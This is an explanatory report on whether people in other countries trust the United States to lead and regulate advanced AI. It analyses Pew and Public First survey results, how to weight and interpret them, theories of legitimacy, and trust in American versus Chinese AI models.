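# International public opinion on trusting the United States to lead advanced AI

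## What does it mean to trust the United States to lead advanced AI?

American companies build the strongest AI models that the public can use, and most of the people these models affect are not American. Researchers have studied whether people in other countries think the United States is ahead in AI, whether they trust it to regulate the technology, and whether they would rather someone else did. The evidence comes mostly from surveys that put the same questions to people in many countries. Nearly all of these surveys cover today's AI or the United States in general. Whether people abroad would accept American control of a far more powerful technology is harder to determine and has to be inferred from their answers.

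### AGI and the forms of American control

That more powerful technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary in how much they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets the threshold much higher, at a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who do it now.

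Pollsters have described something less capable than advanced AI to survey respondents. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Pew's interviewers introduced AI as technology that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. That description would not lead respondents to picture a machine that could replace most professionals.

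US-controlled AGI means AGI built in the United States whose use is decided by the American government, American companies or both. Private laboratories might build it under US law, which is close to the present arrangement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes AI development as mainly private, with minimal oversight, then examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of it. The United States might instead share a project with allies. Forethought envisions a coalition of democracies, including the United States, whose governments would sponsor and meaningfully oversee the work. If the partners had enough say, the project would no longer be US-controlled, but nobody has defined how much say that would take.

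The boundary between companies and government is also changing. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. People abroad who say today that they trust or distrust "the United States" on AI cannot know which of these arrangements they are judging.

If Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is right, the choice between trusting the US government and trusting a US company matters less to people abroad than it first seems. The paper is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow very fast and become concentrated in a few hands. Whoever led this process might become a world government in all but name. The paper argues that a private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts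 with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize control of it. So even if a company builds AGI, its government may ultimately control it.

People in Seoul or São Paulo don't elect the US government. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that democratic governments answer to their own people, not to everyone whose legitimate interests their actions seriously affect. They consider this a deep flaw from any moral standpoint that counts all people, and it would remain even if American elections worked perfectly.

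### Five attitudes that are easy to confuse

"Trusting the United States to lead in AI" can mean at least five different things. Surveys usually measure one of them, and commentators often treat the result as if it covered the rest.

1. Thinking the United States is ahead. Sample question: which country is leading in AI? The British polling firm Public First asked about this in a 2026 survey which, according to GZERO Media (2026), reached more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question in June 2026, about whether the United States or China is more advanced.
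2. Liking the United States. Sample question: do you have a favourable or an unfavourable opinion of the United States? Pollsters call the result favourability. A close relative is general trust. Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), from an Australian think tank, has the wording "How much do you trust the following countries to act responsibly in the world?" Neither question mentions AI.
3. Trusting the US government to regulate AI. Sample question: how much trust do you have in the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively? This is Pew's question, and the share who answer "a lot" or "some" is what "trust to regulate AI" means from here on.
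4. Trusting American AI products. Sample question: which countries' AI models do you trust? Public First asked about this as well, and The Next Web reported that people put models from their own country first.
5. Believing that the United States has the right to decide for others. No cross-national survey commonly asks this. A direct question would have to run something like: "If the United States makes a decision about advanced AI that affects your country, should your country accept it even if your government disagrees?"

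A Canadian could use an American chatbot every day, believe that American laboratories lead the world in AI, have a low opinion of the current administration, and find it outrageous for Washington to decide anything about AI for Canada. These views are consistent because whether a country is ahead is a question of fact, and people who believe it is ahead may admire or dread its lead.

Poushter and colleagues found that people with a more positive view of the United States were generally more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Answers about AI may therefore partly reflect people's general opinion of the country, which is a reason for caution in using one attitude as a measure of another.

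Pew's wording also has limits. It names "the United States", so respondents might have been thinking of the president, Congress, the courts or just the country in general. It also asks about regulating "effectively", and someone could think American regulators are highly competent but still expect them to serve Americans' interests.

### Legitimacy and political support

A belief that the United States has the right to decide for others would be a belief about its legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of the word. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, meaning that it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance with them. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it has that right. Sociological legitimacy is usually called perceived legitimacy, and it is the only kind that a poll could measure directly.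 A project could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, it might win wide acceptance through propaganda without having the right to rule.

In a 2019 framework for studying international organisations, the political scientists Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn use legitimacy in the perceived sense, meaning an audience's belief that an institution exercises its authority appropriately. Verhaegen et al. combine this with the idea of a right to rule, so that people must regard an organisation as both having that right and exercising it appropriately. Such beliefs can come from procedure (who decides, and how) or from performance (what the decisions achieve). *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025) reviews many experiments that vary these features and record how people's opinions shift. Researchers therefore have the tools to study such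 beliefs, but they have mostly applied them to bodies that states join, like the United Nations, and a national AGI project would be a different kind of institution.

Accepting an authority also involves more than benefiting from it. Buchanan and Keohane tie legitimacy to what philosophers call content-independent reasons, which are reasons to comply with a rule whatever one thinks of it. They give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the rules and so has a reason to follow even a rule they consider useless. For AGI, the test is whether people comply when they disagree. If South Korea's government went along with an American restriction on some AI system, that would be little evidence that it recognised American authority if it wanted the same restriction anyway, and stronger evidence if it thought the restriction mistaken.

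A country may use American AI because it has no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes legitimate authority from authority that is merely effective. If American companies held the only AGI, other countries might follow American rules for the same reason that small states join the World Trade Organization, which is that staying out would leave them much worse off. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that this kind of agreement is voluntary enough to confer legitimacy, even when the state that agrees is a democracy. The use of American AI abroad is therefore weak evidence that anyone accepts American control of it.

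Opinion of the United States changes with its presidents, and AGI could outlast several of them. David Easton, in work including *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), distinguished two kinds of political support. Specific support is satisfaction with what the people in office are currently doing. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself, and it can survive a bad government because it draws on what Easton called a reservoir of goodwill. Writing after Watergate, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. People abroad could now make a similar shift, from disliking an administration to concluding that the United States is unreliable.

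*The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) tested Easton's distinction between satisfaction with a government and deeper political support, using 29 waves of a German panel that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2016 and 2024. Satisfaction with the government fluctuated more than the deeper attitudes, as Easton would have expected. But the measures all lay along a single dimension instead of two, and a change in almost any of them tended to predict later changes in the others. There was only weak evidence that deeper support forms a protective reservoir. The study covers Germans judging German institutions, and Easton's theory concerns citizens and their own political system, so applying it to foreigners' views of the United States is an analogy. If the German pattern did carry over, anger at one administration might also reduce deeper trust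 in the country.

### How to read a cross-national poll

A probability sample gives nearly everyone in a population a known chance of selection, for example by dialling random telephone numbers or visiting randomly chosen homes. Pew uses probability samples. For its 2025 survey, it interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia. An opt-in online panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Pollsters weight both kinds of sample to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can do little to correct for other differences between people who join online panels and people who never would.

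Those differences matter more than usual in surveys about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly had heard more about AI in every country surveyed, and tended to be more excited about it. People who are enthusiastic about AI were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing about AI. An online panel there would miss most of them, and would probably overstate how much Kenyans know about AI and how positively they feel about it. Probability samples have problems too. Only about 3% of the Americans Pew originally approached for its US panel answered the March 2025 survey.

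The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and a share near one half. Weighting widens it somewhat. The margin on the change between two such polls is a little over 4 points, because both have sampling error, so a fall of 3 points from one year to the next may be due to chance. The margin also leaves out errors from question wording, translation or a skewed sample, and the formula has no firm basis for an opt-in panel.

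"Don't know" answers can change a result a good deal. On trust in the United States to regulate AI, 27% of Japanese respondents were not sure, against 3% of Australians. Some of that gap may reflect real uncertainty in Japan, and some may come from the difference between talking to an interviewer and filling in a form. When Public First asked Americans who leads in AI, 51% named their own country, 24% named China, and 25% did not know, according to Futurism. About half of those who did not name the United States therefore expressed no view, and should not be counted as doubting its lead.

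Net trust is the percentage of people who trust minus the percentage who distrust, so it can differ between countries where the same percentage trust. In Pew's data, 35% of people in each of the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina trusted the United States to regulate AI.

| Country | Trust | Distrust | Not sure | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 35% | 56% | 9% | −21 |
| Brazil | 35% | 45% | 18% | −10 |
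| Argentina | 35% | 41% | 24% | −6 |

The Dutch largely distrusted the United States, while many Argentines had no opinion. But net trust also hides differences, because a country split evenly between trust and distrust and a country where nobody has an opinion both score zero.

Pew summarizes results across countries with the median, the middle value when the countries are ranked by their result. The median share who trusted the United States to regulate AI was 37%. That figure includes Americans judging their own country, and the median of the other 24 publics was 36%. Each country counts once, so Greece weighs as much as India, where 64% trusted the United States. An average weighted by population would be well above the median. The median describes the typical country surveyed, not the typical person, and it depends on which countries Pew chose to include. Its 2025 list had nine members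 of the European Union and three countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

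## Do people in other countries trust the United States to regulate AI?

More people distrusted than trusted the United States to regulate AI in 15 of the 24 foreign countries Pew surveyed in 2025, including 11 of the 12 NATO allies. Trust was more common in the other nine, which include India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Because these countries are so populous, about half of all adults in the 24 countries trusted the United States. Pew published a second round of results in September 2026, which some news reports presented as China taking the lead. Most of the countries behind that claim had not been asked the question in 2025, so the results can't show whether opinion there changed.

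### What Pew asked in 2025

Poushter and colleagues asked people how much they trust the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI. Respondents could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "no trust at all", and Pew counts the last two as distrust. Interviewers also offered "not sure", which probably kept some people from guessing.

The interviews outside the United States ran from 8 January to 26 April 2025. President Trump took office on 20 January and announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, so people in different countries may have been reacting to different events.

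Across all 25 countries, Americans included, these were the medians:

| Regulator | Trust | Distrust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Trust in the United States varied widely by country, from 79% in Nigeria to 21% in France. The last column of the full results below gives a rough estimate of each country's adult population.

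| Country | Trust US | Distrust US | Trust EU | Trust China | Trust own country | Adults (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 11% | 72% | 79% | 46% | 120 |
| Israel | 70% | 22% | 54% | 22% | 72% | 6 |
| India | 64% | 17% | 44% | 27% | 89% | 1,000 |
| Kenya | 62% | 18% | 58% | 61% | 54% | 30 |
| South Korea | 58% | 26% | 53% | 21% | 55% | 45 |
| Hungary | 56% | 32% | 56% | 43% | 56% | 8 |
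| Indonesia | 54% | 33% | 58% | 64% | 74% | 200 |
| South Africa | 50% | 35% | 42% | 57% | 64% | 45 |
| United States | 44% | 47% | 43% | 13% | 44% | 265 |
| Japan | 41% | 32% | 43% | 7% | 41% | 105 |
| Greece | 37% | 58% | 38% | 34% | 22% | 8 |
| Poland | 37% | 52% | 44% | 13% | 53% | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 48% | 56% | 24% | 57% | 55 |
| Argentina | 35% | 41% | 31% | 39% | 33% | 35 |
| Brazil | 35% | 45% | 26% | 32% | 36% | 160 |
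| Netherlands | 35% | 56% | 68% | 25% | 68% | 15 |
| Spain | 34% | 56% | 61% | 31% | 55% | 40 |
| Canada | 33% | 56% | 57% | 17% | 64% | 35 |
| Germany | 33% | 56% | 71% | 23% | 70% | 70 |
| Italy | 32% | 52% | 42% | 33% | 37% | 50 |
| Australia | 30% | 67% | 59% | 15% | 65% | 20 |
| Sweden | 25% | 58% | 54% | 15% | 55% | 8 |
| Mexico | 24% | 60% | 35% | 38% | 50% | 95 |
| Turkey | 23% | 66% | 36% | 32% | 60% | 65 |
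| France | 21% | 71% | 47% | 17% | 47% | 55 |

Having a military alliance with the United States was not associated with trusting it to regulate AI. Hungary was the only NATO ally where more people trusted than distrusted it. Among its treaty allies in the Asia-Pacific region, most South Koreans trusted it, more Japanese trusted than distrusted it, though many were unsure, and two-thirds of Australians distrusted it. In the countries bordering the United States, 56% of Canadians and 60% of Mexicans distrusted it.

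Most people who trusted the United States to regulate AI trusted it only somewhat. In the median foreign country, 11% of people had a lot of trust in the United States, while about 20% had none. In Australia, only 3% had a lot of trust and 35% had none. Nigeria and Israel were the exceptions, with 47% and 39% having a lot of trust. Many people who have only some trust could plausibly lose it after a single scandal, though Pew did not test this.

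Americans were split, with 44% trusting the United States to regulate AI and 47% not trusting it. People in eight other countries trusted the United States on this more than Americans did. Americans trusted the European Union about as much as their own country. The split was partly along party lines, with 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusting the United States, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic.

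In a later Pew survey, reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop it responsibly. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the 47% who expressed distrust in 2025, because the later question was about confidence in the government, while the 2025 question named only "the United States".

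### Trust in other regulators

People in some countries are more trusting than others, whichever regulator they are asked about. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the United States, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the EU. In Kenya, about 60% trusted each of these three foreign regulators. In Argentina and Brazil, no more than 39% trusted any of the four regulators. Respondents rated each regulator separately, so a high share for the United States is not evidence that people prefer it. Comparing the four answers within a country is a better guide to preference.

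In this comparison, the United States was not clearly the most trusted of the four in any foreign country. It came first in Kenya, one point ahead of China, and in South Korea, three points ahead of South Korea's own government or institutions. It tied for first with China in Nigeria, and with both the EU and Hungary itself in Hungary. Pew averaged about 1,180 interviews per foreign country, and gaps of one to three points in samples of that size may well be due to chance.

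In 15 of the 24 countries, people trusted their own country most to regulate AI, alone or tied with another. Trust in their own country exceeded trust in the United States by as much as 37 points in Germany and Turkey, and by 35 in Australia. Even in India, where trust in the United States was higher than in most of the countries, at 64%, 89% of people trusted India, and 71% trusted it a lot.

In five countries, more people trusted the United States to regulate AI than trusted their own country to do so. The gap was small in Argentina and South Korea, 8 points in Kenya, 15 in Greece and 33 in Nigeria. The Greek gap is mainly due to low trust in Greece itself, which only 22% of Greeks trusted, the lowest figure for any public judging its own country. Greeks trusted the EU, the United States and China more, at levels within four points of each other, but 58% still distrusted the United States.

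People's trust in their own country to regulate AI depends partly on what they think of its government and how they feel about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries polled. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Few people know much about AI regulation in their own country, let alone in another, so many probably answered from a general sense of the government and of AI. Similar attitudes help explain trust in the United States, which was higher among people who liked the country and, in many places, among people on the political right.

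The EU's median was 16 points higher than that of the United States, partly because the survey included nine EU member states. More people trusted the EU than the United States in eight of them, and the two tied in Hungary. Respondents in these countries were judging a body that their own governments help run and whose AI law applies to them. In several, about as many people trusted the EU as trusted their own country: 71% and 70% in Germany, 68% for both in the Netherlands, and 47% for both in France.

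Outside the EU, trust in the EU and the United States to regulate AI was much closer than the medians suggest. Across the 15 non-EU countries surveyed, excluding the United States, the median was 53% for the EU and 41% for the United States. But the United States had the higher figure in eight of those countries, and the EU in seven. The EU's leads tended to be large, as in Australia (29 points) and Canada (24 points), while the US leads were mostly smaller. The largest exception was India, where the United States led by 20 points.

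Views of the EU also vary by education and party. In 19 countries, people with more education were more likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. In the UK, 67% of those who had studied beyond secondary school did, compared with 49% of those who had not. Poushter and colleagues found that 43% of supporters of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. Within each European country, an American lead in AI would therefore be opposed by different people from those who oppose the EU.

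China had the lowest median, but in 2025 it was already more trusted than the United States in several countries. It led by 14 points in Mexico, 10 in Indonesia, 9 in Turkey and 7 in South Africa, and by smaller margins in Argentina and Italy. These were mostly middle-income countries, which matters for interpreting the 2026 results.

### The typical country and the typical person

To find out what share of people trusted the United States, we need to multiply each country's result by its adult population, add up the products, and divide by the total population:

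weighted trust = Σ(*N* × *t*) / Σ*N*

Here *N* is a country's adult population and *t* is the share who trust the United States. For India, 1,000 million × 0.64 gives 640 million people. Indonesia adds 108 million, Nigeria about 95 million, and France, a large European country, fewer than 12 million. Across the 24 foreign countries, about 1,190 million of 2,300 million adults trust the United States, or 52%, compared with a country median of 36%. Weighting by population also lowers distrust, from a median of 50% to 32%.

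India accounts for more than half of the people who trusted the United States. Without India, the weighted figure drops to 42%. Excluding Indonesia and Nigeria as well lowers it to 36%, the same as the median, so these three countries account for the whole difference between the two measures.

Weighting also changes which regulator comes first.

| Regulator | Median of 24 countries | Weighted by adults | Weighted, without India |
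|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 54% | 47% | 49% |
| United States | 36% | 52% | 42% |
| China | 29% | 33% | 38% |

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described the EU as more trusted "globally" than the United States or China, based on Pew's medians across 25 countries. That is true of the typical country on Pew's list. But if we count people instead of countries, the 2025 data suggest that more people trust the United States than the EU, though this lead depends entirely on India.

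Rounding in the population figures has little effect on the weighted result. Adding 50 million adults to India would raise it by only about a quarter of a point. An error of 5 points in the Indian survey result would move it by about 2 points, enough to lower it to half or just below. It is also unclear what Indian respondents had in mind when they answered. Only 46% said they had heard even a little about AI, yet 81% expressed trust or distrust in the United States to regulate it. At least a third therefore gave an opinion on the United States without having said they had heard of AI.

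Missing countries are another problem, and they affect the two measures very differently. Pew did not survey China, which has roughly 1.1 billion adults. If, hypothetically, 20% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI, adding China would lower the weighted figure from 52% to about 42%, but the median only from 36% to 35%. The 24 countries contain about two-fifths of the world's adults, so neither figure represents world opinion.

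Which measure to use depends on the question. The median is better for judging how an American proposal on AI would be received in a typical capital, since each government decides for itself and would hear from its own voters. To estimate how many of the people affected by American decisions trust the United States to make rules for AI, the weighted figure is better.

### The 2026 round

Pew returned to the subject in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026), a report on 37 countries published on 17 September 2026. Its chapter on regulation, *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, repeats the previous year's findings that trust in each regulator is correlated with general favourability towards it and that many people trust their own country most.

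The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reported that a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gave the number of countries and regions as 12. Even on the figures most favourable to China, fewer than half of people in the median country trusted it.

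The 35% median and the 37% median from 2025 come from different sets of countries, so the two-point difference does not show that trust in the United States fell. The News International reported that the publics of Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem (which Pew treats as one place) trusted China more than the United States or the EU. None of these five places was in the 2025 survey. If all five are among the seven middle-income countries, at most two of the seven could have been asked the question in both years.

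There may have been no overlap. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 36 places outside the United States between February and May 2026. These were the 24 foreign countries from 2025 and 12 new places: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. CGTN's count of 12 would fit if Pew had asked the trust question only in places where it had not asked it before. However, ten of the new places are middle-income, and the press report gives seven, so the counts don't show whether Pew did this.

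The choice of countries can greatly change the result. Nine of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey were middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Their median trust in the United States was 50%, compared with 37% for all 25 countries. Comparing only middle-income countries would therefore show a fall of 15 points, from 50% to 35%, instead of two points. That comparison also fails, because the two sets of countries still differ.

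Now remove India and Nigeria from the nine, which leaves seven middle-income countries, the same number as in the 2026 headline.

| Countries | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all 25 | 37% | 53% | 27% |
| 2025, nine middle-income | 50% | 42% | 39% |
| 2025, seven middle-income, without India and Nigeria | 35% | 36% | 39% |
| 2026, seven middle-income | 35% | 34% | 43% |

China moves from last place to first between the second and third rows without any change in opinion, since all of the answers date from early 2025. The resulting figures are also close to those of 2026. I chose which two countries to remove, and other choices would favour the United States. There are 36 ways to pick seven of these nine countries, and the American median is 35% in ten of them, 50% in sixteen and 54% in ten. With so few countries and such large differences between them, the median of seven depends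 heavily on which countries are included.

"China now leads" fairly describes the middle-income countries behind the 2026 medians, but it would be wrong to extend it to the rest of the world. The places The News International named are all in Asia. A year earlier, Pew found that Indians were more than twice as likely to trust the United States to regulate AI as to trust China, and Japanese almost six times as likely. The 2026 medians don't suggest that either public has reversed its view.

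Trust may still have shifted towards China. Moira Fagan, one of the Pew researchers, told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year, which probably contributed to its results on AI. If so, China may also have gained trust on AI in Mexico or South Africa, where it was ahead in 2025, but that is an inference from general opinion of China. To measure the change directly, Pew would have to compare answers to the same question in the same countries, and it has a 2025 baseline for 24 of them.

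## Do they trust American AI more than Chinese AI?

A 15-country poll from June 2026 suggests that people trust American AI more than Chinese AI. On balance, respondents trusted American models and distrusted Chinese ones. Yet in 11 of the 15 countries, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. Most of those who distrusted American models used them anyway, so the popularity of American AI abroad is a poor measure of how much people trust it.

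### China ahead, America more trusted

Public First, a British polling firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, or about 1,200 per country if the samples were similar in size. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists the countries as Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. The firm did not poll China.

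*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, Politico, 2026) reported that the United States came out ahead only among Americans, Japanese, Indians and Vietnamese. *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* (Wilkins) gives figures for five countries. The last column is the remainder after the two named answers.

| Country | US ahead | China ahead | Everyone else |
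|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 30% |

China was the most common answer in Mexico, Canada, France and the UK, but fewer than half of people in each country gave it. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* described the results as a clear majority for China in 11 countries, which the table doesn't support. Germans were the least likely to name the United States, at 23%.

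The belief that China leads also doesn't fit well with how the models perform. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* cites a ranking of models on web development in which eight of the top ten came from the American company Anthropic and the other two, ranked eighth and ninth, were Chinese. Respondents may have been thinking of something else, such as low prices or how fast China has caught up.

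People trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web. Japan ranked first in overall net trust with a score of +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8 (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*).

Japan ranked first even though few people outside Japan have ever used a Japanese chatbot. Most of those who said they trusted Japanese models were probably going by their opinion of Japan. The American and Chinese scores may also partly reflect each country's reputation.

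Leaving China out of the poll might have lowered its score, because people favour their own country's models, but this can't explain much of the 24-point gap. If Public First had polled China too and found net trust in Chinese models of +80 there, China's overall score, with each country weighted equally, would have risen from −8 to (15 × −8 + 80) / 16 = −2.5. Removing Americans from the US score would also make little difference. If their net trust in American models was +50, the average for the other 14 countries would be about +14 instead of +16.

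### What net trust hides

Net trust is the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it, so it doesn't show how many have no view. The Next Web reported that 19% of non-Americans distrusted American models. If about the same share of all respondents distrusted them, a score of +16 means that about 35% trusted them and nearly half took neither side. Those who trusted American models would then outnumber those who distrusted them, but still be a minority.

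China's net trust score of −8 could mean that 10% of people trust Chinese models and 18% distrust them, or that 44% trust them and 52% distrust them. In the first case, most people would be indifferent to Chinese AI. In the second, a government that adopted it would have many supporters and slightly more opponents. The second case fits better with The Next Web's report that Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

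An overall score can also hide differences between countries. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 79% of Nigerians trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 7% of Japanese. If opinion of Chinese models varies nearly as much, China's overall score of −8 could combine a score well above zero in Nigeria with one far below zero in Japan. The United States could then be less trusted than China in several of the 15 countries while leading comfortably overall.

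The 15-country poll may also underrepresent people who are rarely online. *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026) describes another Public First poll from the same year as an anonymous online survey, weighted to match the population on age, gender, region and social grade. If the firm used the same method in all 15 countries, it would have missed many such people in Nigeria, India and Indonesia, who might trust both American and Chinese models less or have no view of either.

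### Two polls of Americans that disagree

In the same month, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults who was ahead in AI and got almost the reverse of Public First's result. The survey, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026.

| Answer | Public First | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 51% | 12% |
| China ahead | 24% | 36% |
| About equal | – | 18% |
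| Not sure | 25% | 33% |

The 39-point gap in the share naming the United States is too large to be due to chance. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 points, and a Public First sample of about 1,200 would have a margin of roughly 3 points.

Differences in the answer options explain some of the gap. Pew let people say that the two countries were about equally advanced, and 18% did. Public First's three reported answers add up to 100%, which leaves no share for people who saw the countries as equal. But even if everyone who gave that answer to Pew had picked the United States instead, China would still have led by 36% to 30%. Among people who named one of the two countries, 68% chose the United States in Public First's poll and 25% did in Pew's.

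The samples differ too. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random (The Next Web, 2026), while Public First probably used people who had signed up to take surveys online and who may be keener on technology. Pew's breakdown suggests that this matters only a little, since 16% of chatbot users said the United States was more advanced, compared with 9% of non-users, and 36% of both groups said China was. Men were the group most likely to name the United States, at 18%, but they still named China more often.

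That leaves the question's wording and the questions asked before it. Pew Research Center (2026) asked which country was "more advanced" in "developing artificial intelligence". Press reports describe Public First's question as about capability and innovation, or about which country was leading. An American could think the United States leads because it has the richest AI companies, and still suspect Chinese technology is more advanced. To find out how much the wording matters, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half a different version.

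Many people evidently have no firm view on who is ahead, so a different question could also change the result in Canada or France, where a third of respondents named neither country. Comparisons between countries within the Public First poll are more reliable than the percentages, because everyone presumably answered the same question. The trust scores also come from a single question wording and could be just as sensitive to it.

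Politicians don't seem to have convinced Americans that the United States is ahead, either. Dahlkamp quotes President Trump saying in June, "We are leading China by a lot." Later that month, 17% of Republicans and people who lean Republican told Pew that the United States was more advanced, while 30% said China was.

In Pew's survey, fewer than half of Americans (43%) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Among adults under 30, 26% called it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. About half of Americans (51%) expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected it to narrow the gap.

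### Competence and good intentions

People can consider a country's AI advanced without trusting it, because trust also depends on what they think its makers intend. A very capable system may be more worrying than a poor one if its makers seem hostile. Two recent studies measured perceived capability and trust separately.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran an experiment with 403 Americans in April 2026. They told some participants that they would be talking to DiscoveryAI, a new model from an American company, and told the others that they would be talking to ZhengheAI, a new model from a Chinese company. Both names were invented, and everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so any difference between the groups came from the label.

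Before the conversation, participants rated the model's competence about equally under either label. They trusted the goodwill and honesty of the "Chinese" model less, by 0.26 standard deviations. This is a small effect, meaning that the average person in the American-label group expressed more of this kind of trust than about 60% of the Chinese-label group.

The chatbot then spent three rounds arguing against each participant's opinion on either government surveillance or social media. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale. Despite participants' initial suspicion of the Chinese model, the label made no detectable difference to this shift, though the experiment could not rule out a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations. Participants also rated the two models as similarly objective afterwards.

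*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) found a similar pattern in China. The study surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025, all of whom had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They trusted the competence of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, slightly more than ChatGPT's, by 0.13 standard deviations. The gap in emotional trust was larger, at 0.38 standard deviations. Emotional trust included whether people would share their feelings with the model and expected it to understand their needs.

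This survey was about two real products, so nationality is only one possible reason for the difference. DeepSeek may handle Chinese better, and ChatGPT is hard to reach from mainland China. The sample also leaned towards young students. Liu and colleagues used one model for everyone, which ruled out differences between products and makes their result stronger evidence that nationality itself matters.

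Both studies took place in either the United States or China, where one of the models was domestic. Brazilians or Indonesians have no such stake in the comparison, and might see both models as foreign or care much less about the label. The studies make it plausible that people elsewhere also judge competence separately from intentions, as the Public First results suggest, but showing this would require running the same experiment in those countries.

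### Trusting a model and trusting a government

People who say they trust ChatGPT may mean only that its answers are usually right. They can check that by using it, and they can stop if it gets worse. They cannot check in the same way what the US government might require of OpenAI in the future, such as handing over foreigners' data or cutting off a country's access. They can therefore reasonably trust an American model but distrust the government with authority over its maker.

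The polls fit this distinction. Pew's 2025 survey covered 12 of the 14 foreign countries in the Public First poll, all except Singapore and Vietnam. Across those 12, average net trust in the United States to regulate AI was about −1, compared with Public First's +16 for American models. Pew's figures again varied widely by country, with −50 in France and +68 in Nigeria.

Some of that 17-point difference may come from the methods. The surveys are a year apart, Public First's score may include Americans, and online samples tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat trust in American models as trust in the US government.

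The two attitudes affect each other. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's advantage in emotional trust was 0.43 points on a five-point scale among people with high trust in their government's handling of AI, but only 0.09 among those with low trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes people who accepted that AI brought benefits but were wary when they thought unaccountable actors controlled it. This wariness could well extend to American AI if people abroad came to think the US government directed it.

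A US-controlled AGI would make the government's role much harder to ignore. Its users would depend on American decisions about who gets access and on what terms. The +16 for today's models is weak evidence of how they would feel about that dependence.

### Which models people use abroad

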